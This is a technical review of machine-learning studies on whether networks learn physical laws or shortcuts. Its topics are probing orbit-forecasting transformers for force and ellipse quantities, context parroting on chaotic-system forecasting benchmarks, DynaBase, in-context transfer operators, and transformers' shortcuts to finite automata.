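Newton's law gives the acceleration, so two exact successive positions are enough to determine the next one if GM is known. Liu and colleagues therefore compared a context of two positions with a context of 100. They searched every layer for the strength of the force and its two components, and for quantities that describe the ellipse. The latter were the half-axes a and b and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector A, which points from the sun towards the closest approach and has a length equal to the eccentricity e when GM =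 1.

The table gives the approximate R² of the best linear probes:

| Quantity | Context of 2 positions | Context of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Shape and orientation of the ellipse | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the short-context network learned a Newtonian world model and the long-context network a Keplerian one. Between these lengths, the ellipse became gradually easier to read from the network and the force harder as the context grew. One caption in the paper's appendix states the opposite, apparently because the labels are swapped. The paper describes the change as a phase transition, but a gradual shift in the scores could also mean that the networks mix the two calculations.

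A score of 0.9 is also fairly high, so each network contained at least a rough version of both descriptions. That score leaves 10% of the variation unexplained, compared with 0.1% or 0.2% for the better-encoded quantities.

Yang (2026), in *Drawing Auxiliary Lines*, used the same kind of probes on transformers with 100 positions of context and also found that the ellipse was easier to read than the force. The average force score was 0.273 below the average ellipse score, while Liu and colleagues' figures imply a gap of only about 0.1. Yang then added the output of a second network, designed to represent the interaction between sun and planet, to the transformer's input. This reduced the gap to 0.115, close to that of Liu and colleagues' unmodified network. The improvement is hard to interpret because the probe may have read the force from the information Yang added. When the transformer had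 access to the second network through a separate attention step, it made little use of it.

### How many revolutions fit into the context

Whether the long-context network could have copied instead of fitting an ellipse depends on how often each orbit repeats. Vanderbei (2025), in *Newton & Kepler*, derives the period of a circular orbit by setting the acceleration needed for circular motion, 4π²r/P², equal to GM/r². The result also holds for ellipses if a replaces r. With GM = 1,

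P = 2πa^1.5

The 100 positions span 19.8 time units, which gives the following figures:

| Semi-major axis | Period | Observations per revolution | Revolutions in the full sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 11 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 31 | 3.2 |
| 1.36 | 10.0 | 50 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 17.8 | 89 | 1.1 |

Every orbit closes before the sequence ends, but some are still open when the network starts forecasting. In the rollout tests, the first position it generates is the 51st, at time 10. Orbits with a above about 1.36 have not closed by then, and they make up about 42% of the data because a is spread evenly between 0.5 and 2. For these orbits, the context contains no earlier pass through the next position, so copying alone cannot produce an accurate forecast.

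Curve fitting can. Every point x on an ellipse with the sun at one focus satisfies

‖x‖ = p − A·x

where p = a(1 − e²). The equation is linear in p and the two components of A, so three exact positions normally determine the ellipse long before the planet completes it. Kepler's second law then supplies the timing. The line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so the next position is the point on the ellipse that makes the next area equal to the last one. Nothing in this procedure requires a force.

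The symmetry of an ellipse makes another shortcut possible. The return half of each orbit mirrors the outward half, and by time 10 every planet in the data has passed its farthest point. A network could find the earlier position whose mirror image is closest to the planet, then predict the mirror image of the position before that one. This requires the axis of the ellipse, which the first position in the context gives because every sequence starts at the closest approach. Probes for a, b and A would not distinguish this method from a full fit, because a network that reflects old positions may also encode the axis.

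Even for closed orbits, copying an earlier position is often inaccurate. On a circular orbit with a = 1, a revolution takes 31.4 observations, so a copy from 31 steps before the target misses by about 0.08. In the tightest, most elongated orbits, the planet moves so fast near the sun that a copy can miss by several times the planet's distance from the sun. A network can reduce these errors by learning the shape of the path.

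### What the probe scores establish

As with the original orbit network, a probe may find the force in a network that fits ellipses. Because GM is always 1 here, the force on a planet of unit mass depends only on its position x:

F = −x/‖x‖³

Averaged over complete orbits, a linear function of the planet's present position would predict the force components with an R² of only about 0.07. Adding the exact velocity would raise this to about 0.5 if all planets circle in the same direction. The score of 0.999 therefore requires a nonlinear calculation inside the network, but that calculation need not be specific to forecasting. The context contains only four numbers, and a wide layer with random weights can provide many nonlinear functions of them for a probe to combine. Probing an untrained network of the same size would show how much of the score comes from this.

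The raw input is much more informative about the ellipse. Over complete revolutions, a planet's average position is −1.5aA, because it spends most of its time far from the sun. A linear fit to this average alone would predict the components of A with an R² of about 0.89. Attention computes averages easily, but a network given only two positions can't average over an orbit. Part of the long-context network's advantage on A could come from averaging, although averaging alone doesn't reach 0.998.

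The comparison between the two networks is also weak evidence of which method transformers tend to learn. Two positions give only two equations for the ellipse's three unknowns, so a two-position context rules out ellipse fitting. The time between the positions would determine the ellipse, but only in combination with the law of motion or Kepler's laws of timing. The short-context network therefore had to learn some form of one-step rule to forecast well. The long-context network is more informative because it could use either method, and its activations encoded the ellipse more accurately than the force.

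It is also unclear how the short-context network would turn the force into a forecast. The simplest method is

xₜ₊₁ = 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁ + 0.04F(xₜ)

where 0.04 is the square of the time step. For an orbit with a = 1 and e = 0.5, this misses the position after closest approach by 0.01. For one with a = 0.5 and e = 0.8, the planet passes the sun at a distance of 0.1, where the force is 100. The formula then places it at x = −3.5, but its true next position has x = −0.29. A network that forecasts such orbits well has to account for how the force changes during the step, or calculate the next position in some other way. Finding the force at the present position doesn't reveal which.

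Liu and colleagues used only linear probes and did not intervene on the encoded force. Of the four criteria that Kantamneni and colleagues applied to oscillators, Liu and colleagues' results most clearly meet the one requiring that a probe can read the quantity. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their probes reveal only implicit knowledge and that a researcher has to know in advance what to look for.

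In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) used a fuller set of controls. They probed video generators for quantities such as speed and gravitational acceleration, using simulated scenes in which they knew the true values. The same probes on the generators' input did much worse for gravity, and shuffling the target values reduced the scores to chance. They also found that adding the direction a probe had found for a rolling object's motion back into the activations could change which way the object rolled. Even in this study, the causal evidence concerned only the direction of rolling, while the evidence for gravity came from probes.

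### Why the longer context forecasts better

The network with the longer context made more accurate forecasts, especially far ahead. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the ellipse fit, which is less sensitive to noise than a calculation from two points.

Suppose a planet moves on a circle of radius 1, and one of the last two positions is wrong by 0.01 along the direction of travel. Dividing by the time step of 0.2 gives a velocity error of 0.05. If the estimated velocity is too high, Newton's law then gives an orbit with a period 18% too long. A forecaster with several revolutions in its context can measure the period directly and average out such errors.

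Butera, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?*, give another reason long contexts help. A model trained on many kinds of series must first identify the process that produced the one it is forecasting. They prove that when the latest observations leave this uncertain, the best possible forecast needs a longer context than the process itself depends on. In one simulation, they generated 1,000 series, each with a different rule for computing the next value from the previous two. Separate models trained on single series needed only two values, but a shared model needed many more.

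This explanation doesn't account for the advantage in Liu and colleagues' experiment, where GM is the same for every planet. But it does apply to the original orbit data, in which the stars' masses varied by a factor of ten. For that data, even a perfect Newtonian forecaster would need at least a third position to measure the acceleration, because two positions don't determine the star's mass. Cutting the context to two positions would therefore not fix the original network unless it was given the mass in some other way.

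### Does generalising far require the force?

Liu and colleagues speculate that a network must learn the mechanism to forecast reliably in situations very different from its training data. In their view, a network that has learned Newton's law can forecast unfamiliar kinds of paths, while one that only fits curves is limited to the kinds it was trained on. The experiment does not test this idea.

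Which method generalises better depends on what changes. If a second large planet disturbs the orbit, a forecaster that adds up forces does better. If the star becomes twice as heavy, a network that learned a two-position rule with GM = 1 underestimates the pull. On a circular orbit of radius 1, its predicted next position is wrong by about 0.04 at every step. The equation for the ellipse and the law of equal areas hold for every stellar mass, so a forecaster remains accurate if it measures the ellipse and the rate at which the planet sweeps out area from the context. A network that uses Newton's law can handle both changes, but only if it can estimate the new mass.

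*Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) provides evidence that a network restricted to the present state can generalise well beyond its training data. In one experiment, a small transformer learned the logistic map, xₜ₊₁ = rxₜ(1 − xₜ). It received r and only the current state, so it had no earlier path to copy or fit. It trained only on values of r between 2 and 3, where the sequence settles on a single number. As r rises above 3, the true sequence settles into cycles of 2, 4, 8 and more values, and eventually becomes chaotic. The network's rollouts reproduced this behaviour, including a cycle of 128 values.

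The same study tested how the network used r by replacing the output of one attention layer with the output computed for a different r. The forecast moved almost completely to the one for that r. The orbit experiment lacks this kind of causal evidence. However, extrapolating in r is unusually easy for the logistic map because the next value is proportional to r. A network that learns this proportionality for r between 2 and 3 can apply it up to 4. The result also doesn't show that a network with a longer context would have failed.

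In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, an essay published with the paper, Liu takes a more permissive view than the paper does. He argues that "world models are not unique" and counts the ellipse fit as a valid one. People can predict where a ball will land by extending its curved path, without calculating forces. He writes that many models may do equally well if the only task is to forecast planets, but more varied tasks might favour Newton's law because it also applies where the geometry of ellipses fails. He also advises against a hard limit on context length, since some tasks, such as video generation, need long-term consistency. Instead, he would encourage some attention heads to use only recent observations and let others use the whole context.

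Some work outside planetary motion supports the idea that variety matters. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, prove that training on many tasks can recover the hidden variables behind the data. Their proof assumes that the model prefers simple functions, and the result is sensitive to the model's architecture. Park found that networks trained on two geographical tasks formed more regular and more similar internal maps than networks trained on one. Early results by Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, also suggest that networks form richer representations when they learn more tasks about integers or permutations.

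Newton's law would gain an advantage only if the added tasks included motion that an ellipse can't fit. Adding more elliptical orbits, or the same orbits around heavier stars, would not be enough. Liu gives the example of chaotic motion, where the path never closes and there is no ellipse to continue.

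## Chaotic systems: forecasting by copying the closest earlier stretch

A chaotic path never repeats exactly, but it keeps returning close to places it has already been, so copying what followed the closest earlier stretch can forecast it for a while. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context Parroting*, wrote a program that only copies, and it forecast chaotic systems better than six pretrained neural networks.

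### Close returns without repetition

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially on average. If two copies of the system start a tiny distance δ₀ apart, their distance after a time t is roughly

δ(t) = δ₀ e^(λt)

until it is about as large as the whole region in which the system moves. The number λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent. The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is how long a small difference takes to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

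A chaotic system cannot return exactly to an earlier state. Its governing rule allows only one future for each state, so an exact return would make the motion repeat in a cycle. Close returns are unavoidable, however, because the motion stays in a bounded region. If that region is divided into N small cells, at least two of any N + 1 observations must share a cell. On a typical chaotic attractor, the set of states that the path settles onto, the path eventually returns near almost every state it has visited.

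In a chaotic system, unlike on a circle, the gap between the present point and its closest earlier match grows as both move forward in time. If the attractor has a width of 1 and the match is off by 0.01, the copied forecast is typically off by 0.3 after 3.4 Lyapunov times. A match ten times as close extends the useful forecast by only 2.3 Lyapunov times.

### Context parroting by hand

Zhang and Gilpin's algorithm has one setting, the length D of the stretch to match:

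1. Take the last D values of the context.
2. Compute their distance from every earlier stretch of D values, leaving out the last D stretches so that the match isn't too close to the end.
3. Choose the earlier stretch with the smallest distance.
4. Copy everything that followed it, up to the end of the context. If the forecast has to be longer, repeat the copied piece.

The logistic map with r = 4, xₜ₊₁ = 4xₜ(1 − xₜ), is chaotic and easy to check with a calculator. Ten successive values, rounded to two decimals, are

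0.98, 0.08, 0.30, 0.84, 0.54, 0.99, 0.02, 0.09, 0.32, 0.87

With D = 2, the stretch to match is (0.32, 0.87). The candidates are:

| Earlier pair | Distance from (0.32, 0.87) |
|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.08 | 1.03 |
| 0.08, 0.30 | 0.62 |
| 0.30, 0.84 | 0.04 |
| 0.84, 0.54 | 0.62 |
| 0.54, 0.99 | 0.25 |
| 0.99, 0.02 | 1.08 |
| 0.02, 0.09 | 0.84 |

The closest pair is (0.30, 0.84). Six values follow it in the context, so the program copies those six and then starts again with 0.54:

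| Steps ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied value | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| True value | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.05 |

The copy stays within 0.1 of the truth for four steps. It is off by 0.23 at the fifth and by about half the full range at the seventh. The governing rule also loses accuracy if it starts from a rounded measurement. Starting from 0.87 instead of 0.8716, it is off by 0.08 after five steps. Long forecasts of individual values therefore fail with either method, and comparisons have to focus on the first few Lyapunov times or on statistical properties of the path.

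### The benchmark on 135 systems

Zhang and Gilpin used a published collection of 135 chaotic systems, including models of neurons, the climate and fluids. Each system has three to six variables. They sampled each system 30 times per Lyapunov time, gave each forecasting model 512 points of one variable as context, and scored its forecast of the next 300 points, or ten Lyapunov times. They did this for every variable, from 20 random starting points per system.

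Five of the six competitors (Chronos, Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Time-MoE and Moirai) are time-series foundation models, trained on huge collections of series to forecast a new series from its context alone. The sixth, DynaMix, is a much smaller network trained only on simulated chaotic and cyclic systems.

Parroting had the lowest forecast error. It also reproduced the attractor's shape most closely, which Zhang and Gilpin measured by comparing how often the true and predicted paths visited each region. Chronos was the best of the transformers but needed about a million times as much computation as parroting.

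Part of parroting's lead at long range comes from the main error measure, which divides each error by the combined size of the true and predicted values. Because Zhang and Gilpin shifted every series to an average of zero, a model that forecasts the average gets the worst possible score of 200. But parroting also led on ordinary squared error, with 0.164 one Lyapunov time ahead, compared with 0.268 for Chronos and between 0.315 and 0.473 for Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM and Time-MoE. Parroting's forecasts stayed valid about 29% longer than Chronos's when the noise was 0.1% of the typical signal, but only 17% longer when it was 10%.

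Chronos did better than parroting when the context was short. A short context seldom contains a close match to copy, and Zhang and Gilpin suggest that Chronos continues the local trend instead. Parroting kept improving as the context grew, but Chronos cannot use more than 512 points.

They also tested four larger systems: measurements from 28 coupled electronic circuits, heartbeat recordings, a simulation of 23 coupled oscillators, and a simulated turbulent flow. The table shows the average absolute error for 50-step forecasts.

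| Data | Parroting | Moirai | Chronos | TimesFM | DynaMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits | 0.083 | 0.213 | 0.111 | 0.196 | 0.425 |
| Heartbeats | 0.624 | 0.684 | 0.873 | 0.723 | 0.777 |
| Coupled oscillators | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.072 | 0.624 | 0.076 |
| Turbulence | 0.403 | 0.382 | 0.431 | 0.510 | 0.505 |

On turbulence, Moirai and Time-MoE (0.394) had slightly lower errors than parroting, but the differences are small compared with the spread between trials, about 0.2. DynaMix reproduced the shape of the turbulent attractor much better, with a mismatch of 0.005 against 0.028, and TimesFM did best on the shape of the circuits' attractor. Parroting's tiny error on the coupled oscillators suggests that their motion nearly repeated within the context, because a copy can't be that accurate without an almost perfect earlier match.

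### Why Chronos copies and other networks go flat

Zhang and Gilpin had already noticed the copying in an earlier study, *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems* (2024). Chronos's forecasts resembled stretches of their context more than the forecasts of NBEATS, the best of the networks trained on the individual systems, did. Zhang and Gilpin also point out that the strategy fails if the system itself drifts, because the attractor changes and old stretches stop being a guide to new ones.

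TimesFM, Time-MoE and Chronos-Bolt instead tended to underestimate the oscillations and drift towards a flat line. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (Yu, Maddix and colleagues, 2025) traces this difference to training. Chronos turns values into tokens and learns a probability for each possible next token, as a language model does. The other networks receive continuous values and learn to minimise a numerical error. Chronos and Chronos-Bolt are useful to compare because they have the same kind of transformer, similar sizes and similar training data.

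A network trained to minimise squared error should forecast a flat line at the average once it can no longer predict the path, even if it has learned the governing rule. If the next value could lie anywhere on the attractor, with variance σ², forecasting the average gives an expected squared error of σ². Copying a value from an unrelated stretch gives 2σ², because the true and copied values vary independently. Parroting always produces realistic oscillations, whether or not their timing is right.

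### How fast copying improves with context

The attractor's dimension d determines how much a longer context helps. Take an attractor of width 1. The share of its points within a small distance ε of a typical point is proportional to ε on a curve, to ε² on a surface, and in general to ε^d. A context of L points then contains about Lε^d points within that distance, and the closest match lies roughly where this number reaches one:

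Lε^d ≈ 1, so ε ≈ L^(−1/d)

The average error of a one-step copy is proportional to the distance of the match, so it shrinks at the same rate.

| Dimension d | Error after a tenfold increase in context | Context needed to cut the error tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/10 | 10 times as long |
| 2 | about 1/3 | 100 times as long |
| 3 | about 1/2 | 1,000 times as long |
| 5 | about 2/3 | 100,000 times as long |

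A closed orbit is a curve, so d = 1 and copying improves fastest on it. The circle with steps of 0.5 radians fits this pattern. The best copy missed by 0.066 with 25 observations and by 0.018 with 88. Chaotic attractors can have fractional dimensions. The attractor of the Lorenz system, a simplified model of atmospheric convection, has a dimension of about 2.05.

Because the copy's error grows exponentially, a longer context helps even less. If a copy becomes useless once its error reaches some fixed size, a tenfold longer context extends the forecast by only ln(10)/d Lyapunov times, or about 1.15 for d = 2.

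Zhang and Gilpin measured the rate of improvement for each of their chaotic systems and found that it had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with 1/d. They also suggest that the formula may explain a finding reported in 2024 by Toni Liu, Nicolas Boullé and colleagues that language models forecast dynamical systems better as the context grows, with the error following a power law. Liu and Boullé's group described this as learning "governing principles". A program that only copies produces the same kind of curve, so the power law alone doesn't support that description. It also doesn't show that the language models copy, because other ways of using the context improve with its length too.

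### DynaBase: from copying to chaos with one number

A forecast that keeps repeating a copied stretch is periodic, so it can't stay chaotic. Hemmer and Durstewitz (2025), in *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics*, showed this with Chronos on the Lorenz system. Chronos's forecast had a Lyapunov exponent of about 0.02, close to the zero expected of a cycle, while the true exponent was about 0.87. Their network, DynaMix, produced 0.96. Zhang and Gilpin reply that a long enough copied stretch can yield realistic estimates. In forecasts of 9,488 steps, parroting ranked the systems by fractal dimension better than DynaMix did (a correlation of 0.72 against DynaMix's 0.52), but ranked them less well by Lyapunov exponent (0.34 against 0.47).

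DynaMix consists of several small recurrent networks and a component that compares the present state with the context to decide how much weight each network gets. It has about 10,000 parameters, and Hemmer and Durstewitz trained it on 34 systems. Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, simplified it piece by piece and checked the forecasts along the way. The trained attention was already putting most of its weight on the nearest point in the context, so they replaced it with a nearest-neighbour search. They ended with a formula that they call DynaBase:

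zₜ₊₁ = αzₜ + βc + (1 − α − β)c′

Here zₜ is the present state, c is the nearest state in the context, and c′ is the state that followed c. Hemmer and colleagues prove that this is the only linear combination of the three, with fixed coefficients, that behaves the same way when someone rotates, reflects or shifts the data. If the formula should also return c′ whenever the present state equals c, then β = −α, which leaves one parameter:

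zₜ₊₁ = c′ + α(zₜ − c)

With α = 0, DynaBase simply copies, and Hemmer and colleagues prove that it reproduces Zhang and Gilpin's algorithm if each state consists of the last D values. With α = 1, it adds the neighbour's step to the present state. With α slightly above 1, the distance from the neighbour grows at each step until another point becomes the nearest. The path can then be chaotic and still stay near the attractor.

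On the circle with steps of 0.5 radians, setting α = 1 roughly halves the error of copying. Some error remains because the offset zₜ − c should turn with the cabin, but DynaBase keeps it pointing the same way. In the logistic example, the nearest earlier value to 0.87 is 0.84, which was followed by 0.54. Copying gives 0.54 and α = 1 gives 0.57, but the true value is 0.45, which would require α ≈ −2.8. Elsewhere on the same map the right α is positive, so no single α can match the governing rule, which stretches differences by different amounts in different places.

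Hemmer and colleagues compared DynaBase with older forecasting methods on 54 systems, using contexts of 2,000 complete states. They measured short-term error over ten steps, relative to the average change from one step to the next.

| Method | Short-term error | Mismatch in attractor shape |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the nearest neighbour's successor | 0.19 | 5.00 |
| Average the successors of three neighbours | 0.24 | 9.73 |
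| DynaBase | 0.13 | 1.76 |
| Fit a local linear rule to the neighbours | 0.01 | 2.25 |

Blending three neighbours was worse than copying one on both measures. Local linear regression had by far the smallest short-term error. It estimates how the neighbourhood stretches and turns, which the single number α can't represent. The comparison leaves out runs that diverged.

The best α depends on whether the goal is to minimize one-step error or to match the attractor's shape. Fitting it to one-step error gave a median of 0.96, which is too low for chaos, while fitting it to the attractor's shape gave 1.009. Only the second fit reproduced the systems' Lyapunov exponents well, with a correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.18 for the first. The mismatch of 1.76 is somewhat favorable because Hemmer and colleagues chose α with the same measure, but choosing it with a different one still gave 2.16. They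 also estimated a fixed value of 1.006 from 30 other systems and applied it unchanged to the test systems, where it performed about as well as networks trained on each system separately.

### Evidence that transformers learn more than one match

Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026), in *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, argue that transformers can use a context in a more sophisticated way than copying. A transfer operator describes how a whole probability distribution over states changes in one step, instead of following a single path. To approximate it, divide the attractor into cells and let Pᵢⱼ be the share of visits to cell i that lead to cell j. If pᵢ(t) is the probability of being in cell i at step t, then

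pⱼ(t + 1) = Σᵢ pᵢ(t) Pᵢⱼ

Suppose an attractor has two lobes, and the path switches lobes with probability 0.1 at each step. After n steps, the probability of being in the starting lobe is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8ⁿ, which is about 0.55 for n = 10. The 0.8 is the second eigenvalue of the table of transition probabilities, and it determines how quickly this probability approaches 0.5. The first eigenvalue is always 1 and corresponds to the distribution that stays the same from one step to the next.

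Bao and colleagues trained small transformers, which had two layers with one attention head each, on a single variable of one system. They sorted its values into 100 bins and gave each bin a token. They then tested the transformer on a different system, with up to 512 tokens of context and no further training, and repeated this for 100 pairs of systems. The transformers' forecasts beat simple baselines such as predicting the mean. The training data contained nothing about the second system, so the transformers had to get anything specific to it from the context.

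By Takens's theorem, several successive values of one variable can give a system's full state, even though a single value doesn't. Bao and colleagues tested whether the transformers use this on a family of systems whose number of variables could be set from 3 to 25. For each system, they looked for the number of past tokens that best accounted for the transformer's predictions. That number rose in proportion to the attractor's dimension, even though the transformer always received just one variable.

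For each short run of tokens, they then pooled the transformers' predictions across many contexts to build a transition table. Its leading eigenvalues closely matched those of a table counted from the true system's complete states. The error in the long-run distribution fell as 1/C, where C is the context length. Counting transitions would produce this rate, because a state that occurs N times gives estimated probabilities whose squared errors shrink as 1/N, and N grows in proportion to C. The attractor's dimension doesn't appear in the exponent because the bins have a fixed size, whereas copying becomes more accurate only by finding closer matches.

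Bao and colleagues present this as a strategy beyond parroting, but the pooled table can't distinguish it from parroting. Suppose the current run of tokens appeared earlier in the context seven times before A and three times before B. A transformer that counts gives A a probability of 70%. A program that copies one match outputs either A or B with certainty, but over many such contexts it outputs A about 70% of the time, so its pooled table would have nearly the same eigenvalues. The 1/C result doesn't settle the question either, because a longer copied stretch also visits the attractor's regions in more accurate proportions. Comparing the transformer's probabilities with the counts inside individual contexts would be a more direct test.

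The two methods are also closely related, since copying is the special case of a weighted average over all matches in which the best match gets all the weight. A complete transfer operator contains the governing rule, up to the size of the cells. A table counted from the context contains only the transitions that occurred there, so it gives no predictions for regions the path has not yet visited. Bao and colleagues also found that training with longer contexts soon stopped improving the loss on unfamiliar systems, which they attribute to the short runs of tokens that the counting strategy needs.

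### Does a model have to beat parroting to know the physics?

Zhang and Gilpin write that a foundation model that can't beat parroting "arguably has failed to learn the underlying physics of the system". This is a reasonable inference for short forecasts of precisely measured chaotic systems, because someone with the equations and an accurate present state would easily beat a copy. The context alone can also be enough to beat it. When the local linear fit had all the variables, its short-term error was about a nineteenth of the nearest-neighbour copy's. A model that loses to parroting under such conditions is failing to use information in its context.

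The inference is weaker at longer range and on other data. Far enough ahead, a model trained on squared error should forecast the average whether or not it has learned the equations, and it will then score worse than parroting on attractor shape. When the data nearly repeat, as the coupled oscillators appear to, copying is so accurate that learning the equations gives little advantage. Noise can also hide an advantage by making the present state uncertain.

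Beating parroting is much weaker evidence that a model has learned the physics. DynaBase beats parroting with one adjustable number and no equations. Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025), in *Panda*, trained a transformer on about 20,000 artificial chaotic systems and designed it for short-term accuracy instead of copying. On 9,300 systems held out of training, it forecast better than Chronos, TimesFM, Time-MoE and DynaMix. Lai and colleagues conclude that Panda learned an effective rule for moving the state forward, partly because its lead persisted in rollouts much longer than its training forecasts. Their main comparison did not include parroting or a local linear fit, and rollout accuracy can't show whether Panda estimates the rule or is just better at interpolating between neighbours. Zhang and Gilpin recommend testing abilities that copying can't imitate, such as inferring a hidden parameter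 or forecasting a regime absent from the context.

*Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models* (Won, 2026) describes a model that clearly doesn't copy but still gets the dynamics wrong. Won gave Chronos-2, a later version of Chronos, the past motion of simulated machines and the past and future forces on them. Its forecasts had an average correlation of 0.78 with the true motion and only 0.16 with a nearest-neighbour copy. Won then changed the future forces and compared the predicted change in motion with the true one. Chronos-2 usually predicted the right direction, but its predicted change was only 0.33 to 0.80 times the true size. For a single mass on a spring, its error was 67% of the true change, while a classical linear model fitted to the same context had an error of 1%. Another 26 minutes of training on simulated machines reduced Chronos-2's error to 17%,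 so most of the shortfall came from its earlier training data rather than a limit on what it could compute.

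## Counting round a cycle and walking on a ring: shortcuts in discrete tasks

Counting modulo n is the discrete version of turning round a circle. A pointer stands on one of n evenly spaced marks, numbered 0 to n − 1, and each move σₜ takes it forward by a whole number of marks:

qₜ = (qₜ₋₁ + σₜ) mod n

"Mod n" means the remainder after division by n. On a clock face, n is 12 and one mark is a turn of 30 degrees. The networks in the earlier sections mostly received past positions. In this task, a network receives only the starting position and the moves, so it has no earlier positions to copy or blend, but it can still take a different kind of shortcut.

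### Adding up the moves

Suppose a pointer starts at 0 on a clock face and moves by 5, 9 and 4. Taking the moves one at a time gives 5, then 14 mod 12 = 2, then 6. Adding the moves first gives 18, and 18 mod 12 is also 6. The sum skips the intermediate positions 5 and 2 and doesn't depend on the order of the moves.

A plain sum fails when order matters. Suppose a square has its top left corner marked and can be given a quarter turn clockwise or flipped left to right. If the turn comes first, the mark goes to the top right and the flip brings it back to the top left. If the flip comes first, the mark goes to the top right and the turn takes it to the bottom right. Both sequences contain one turn and one flip, so counting the moves gives the same result for both.

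The mark's final corner can still be calculated without following the moves one at a time, though the calculation is longer. Suppose the corners are numbered 0 to 3 clockwise from the top left. A turn takes corner p to p + 1 and a flip takes it to 1 − p, both modulo 4. Every move adds 1, but a flip first reverses the sign of the total so far. For a mark that starts at corner 0, each move therefore counts as +1 if an even number of flips come after it and −1 if an odd number do. Turn then flip gives −1 + 1 = 0, and flip then turn gives 1 + 1 = 2, as before. A network can do this in two stages, by counting the flips after each move and then adding up the signed moves.

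These shortcuts combine the transitions defined by the task's rule rather than interpolating, so they work even if the pointer has never been near its final position before.

### How many layers a transformer needs

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea that transformers learn such shortcuts. (This is a different group from the Liu and colleagues who studied planetary orbits.) The paper considers any system with finitely many states and a fixed rule for how each input changes the state. A recurrent network can follow the rule directly, one input at a time, while a transformer passes all inputs through a fixed number of layers, usually far fewer than the number of inputs. The paper defines a shortcut as a solution whose number of layers grows more slowly than the number of inputs, T. It also limits the width of the layers, which excludes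 a giant table of all possible sequences.

A sequence of T moves always has a shortcut with about log T layers. Each move can be written as a table that lists where it sends every state, and any two successive tables can be combined into one. Combining tables in pairs reduces 100 of them to 50, then 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and 1, so seven rounds replace 100 steps. The moves stay in order because only neighbouring tables are combined.

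Many systems can be built from counters and resettable memory units, and for these the number of layers need not grow with T at all. The square is an example, with one counter for flips and one for signed moves. For rearrangements of five objects, the number of layers must grow with T unless TC⁰ and NC¹, two classes of computation that theorists believe to be different, are the same.

Two layers are enough to track the position of a walker on a line with two ends, like the one in Vafa and colleagues' tests. The network finds the last time the walker was at an end and adds up the moves since then. Liu and colleagues found attention heads in one trained network that picked out the latest visit to each end.

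### When the shortcut fails

Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 systems, using random sequences of 100 moves and the correct state after each move. Training used at most a million sequences, a tiny fraction of those possible. For every system, including rearrangements of five objects, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. Training was unstable, though, and the more complex systems, where the order of moves matters, needed more layers.

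Accuracy fell when the test sequences differed from the training ones. In the parity task, the inputs are 0s and 1s, and the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. On average, half of the training inputs were 1s, and the networks made more errors as the share of 1s in the test sequences moved away from a half. A network would fail in this way if it counted the 1s and learned separately whether each count was odd or even. Fewer than one in a billion random sequences of length 100 contain 80 or more 1s, so the network would not learn from training that 80 is even.

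Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training helped but did not solve the problem. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, kept perfect accuracy in both tests. It also performed better when the training data revealed only a few of the states.

With step-by-step supervision, a transformer matched the LSTM on unusual inputs and on longer sequences. Liu and colleagues trained it to write down each state before predicting the next, and biased its attention towards recent tokens, so it needed only the last state and the next move.

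These results led Liu and colleagues to distinguish two senses of "shortcut". A computational shortcut reaches the answer in fewer sequential steps and can be exact. A statistical shortcut relies on a pattern that holds in the training data but fails elsewhere. The parity networks probably combined the two. Adding up the 1s is a valid computational shortcut, but the network must then map a count of up to 100 to one of two states, and it learns to do so only for counts that appear in the training data.

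Copying from an earlier turn of the Ferris wheel is a statistical shortcut, because it fails when the wheel changes speed. A computational shortcut can contain the whole governing rule, so skipping the intermediate states is not by itself evidence that a network lacks the rule.

### What later work found

Some language models combine moves as the theory describes. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained or fine-tuned models to follow the order of objects through a series of rearrangements. The models learned one of two methods. One closely resembles combining tables in pairs. The other begins with parity, meaning whether the rearrangements amount to an even or odd number of swaps. Parity is easy to compute and rules out half of the possible orders, 60 of 120 for five objects. The network then narrows down the rest by combining moves.

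Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, turned the same problem into computer code, with print statements that reveal the state along the way. The models had to predict the next token, as language models normally do. Transformers failed, while recurrent networks with a linear memory update succeeded if they could track states at all. The transformers' failure fits the earlier finding that they struggle when training reveals few of the states.

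Writing out the steps does not always prevent shortcuts either. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of add(square(double(2)), 1) modulo 10, whose steps produce 4, 6 and 7. A model that sees the full record of its steps can learn to copy an intermediate value that happens to equal the final answer in the training data. The accuracy of such models collapsed on records only modestly longer than those in training. Models that solved each subproblem in a separate context and passed on only the answer stayed accurate on much longer problems. With enough training data, the two kinds of model were almost equally accurate on test problems like those in training.

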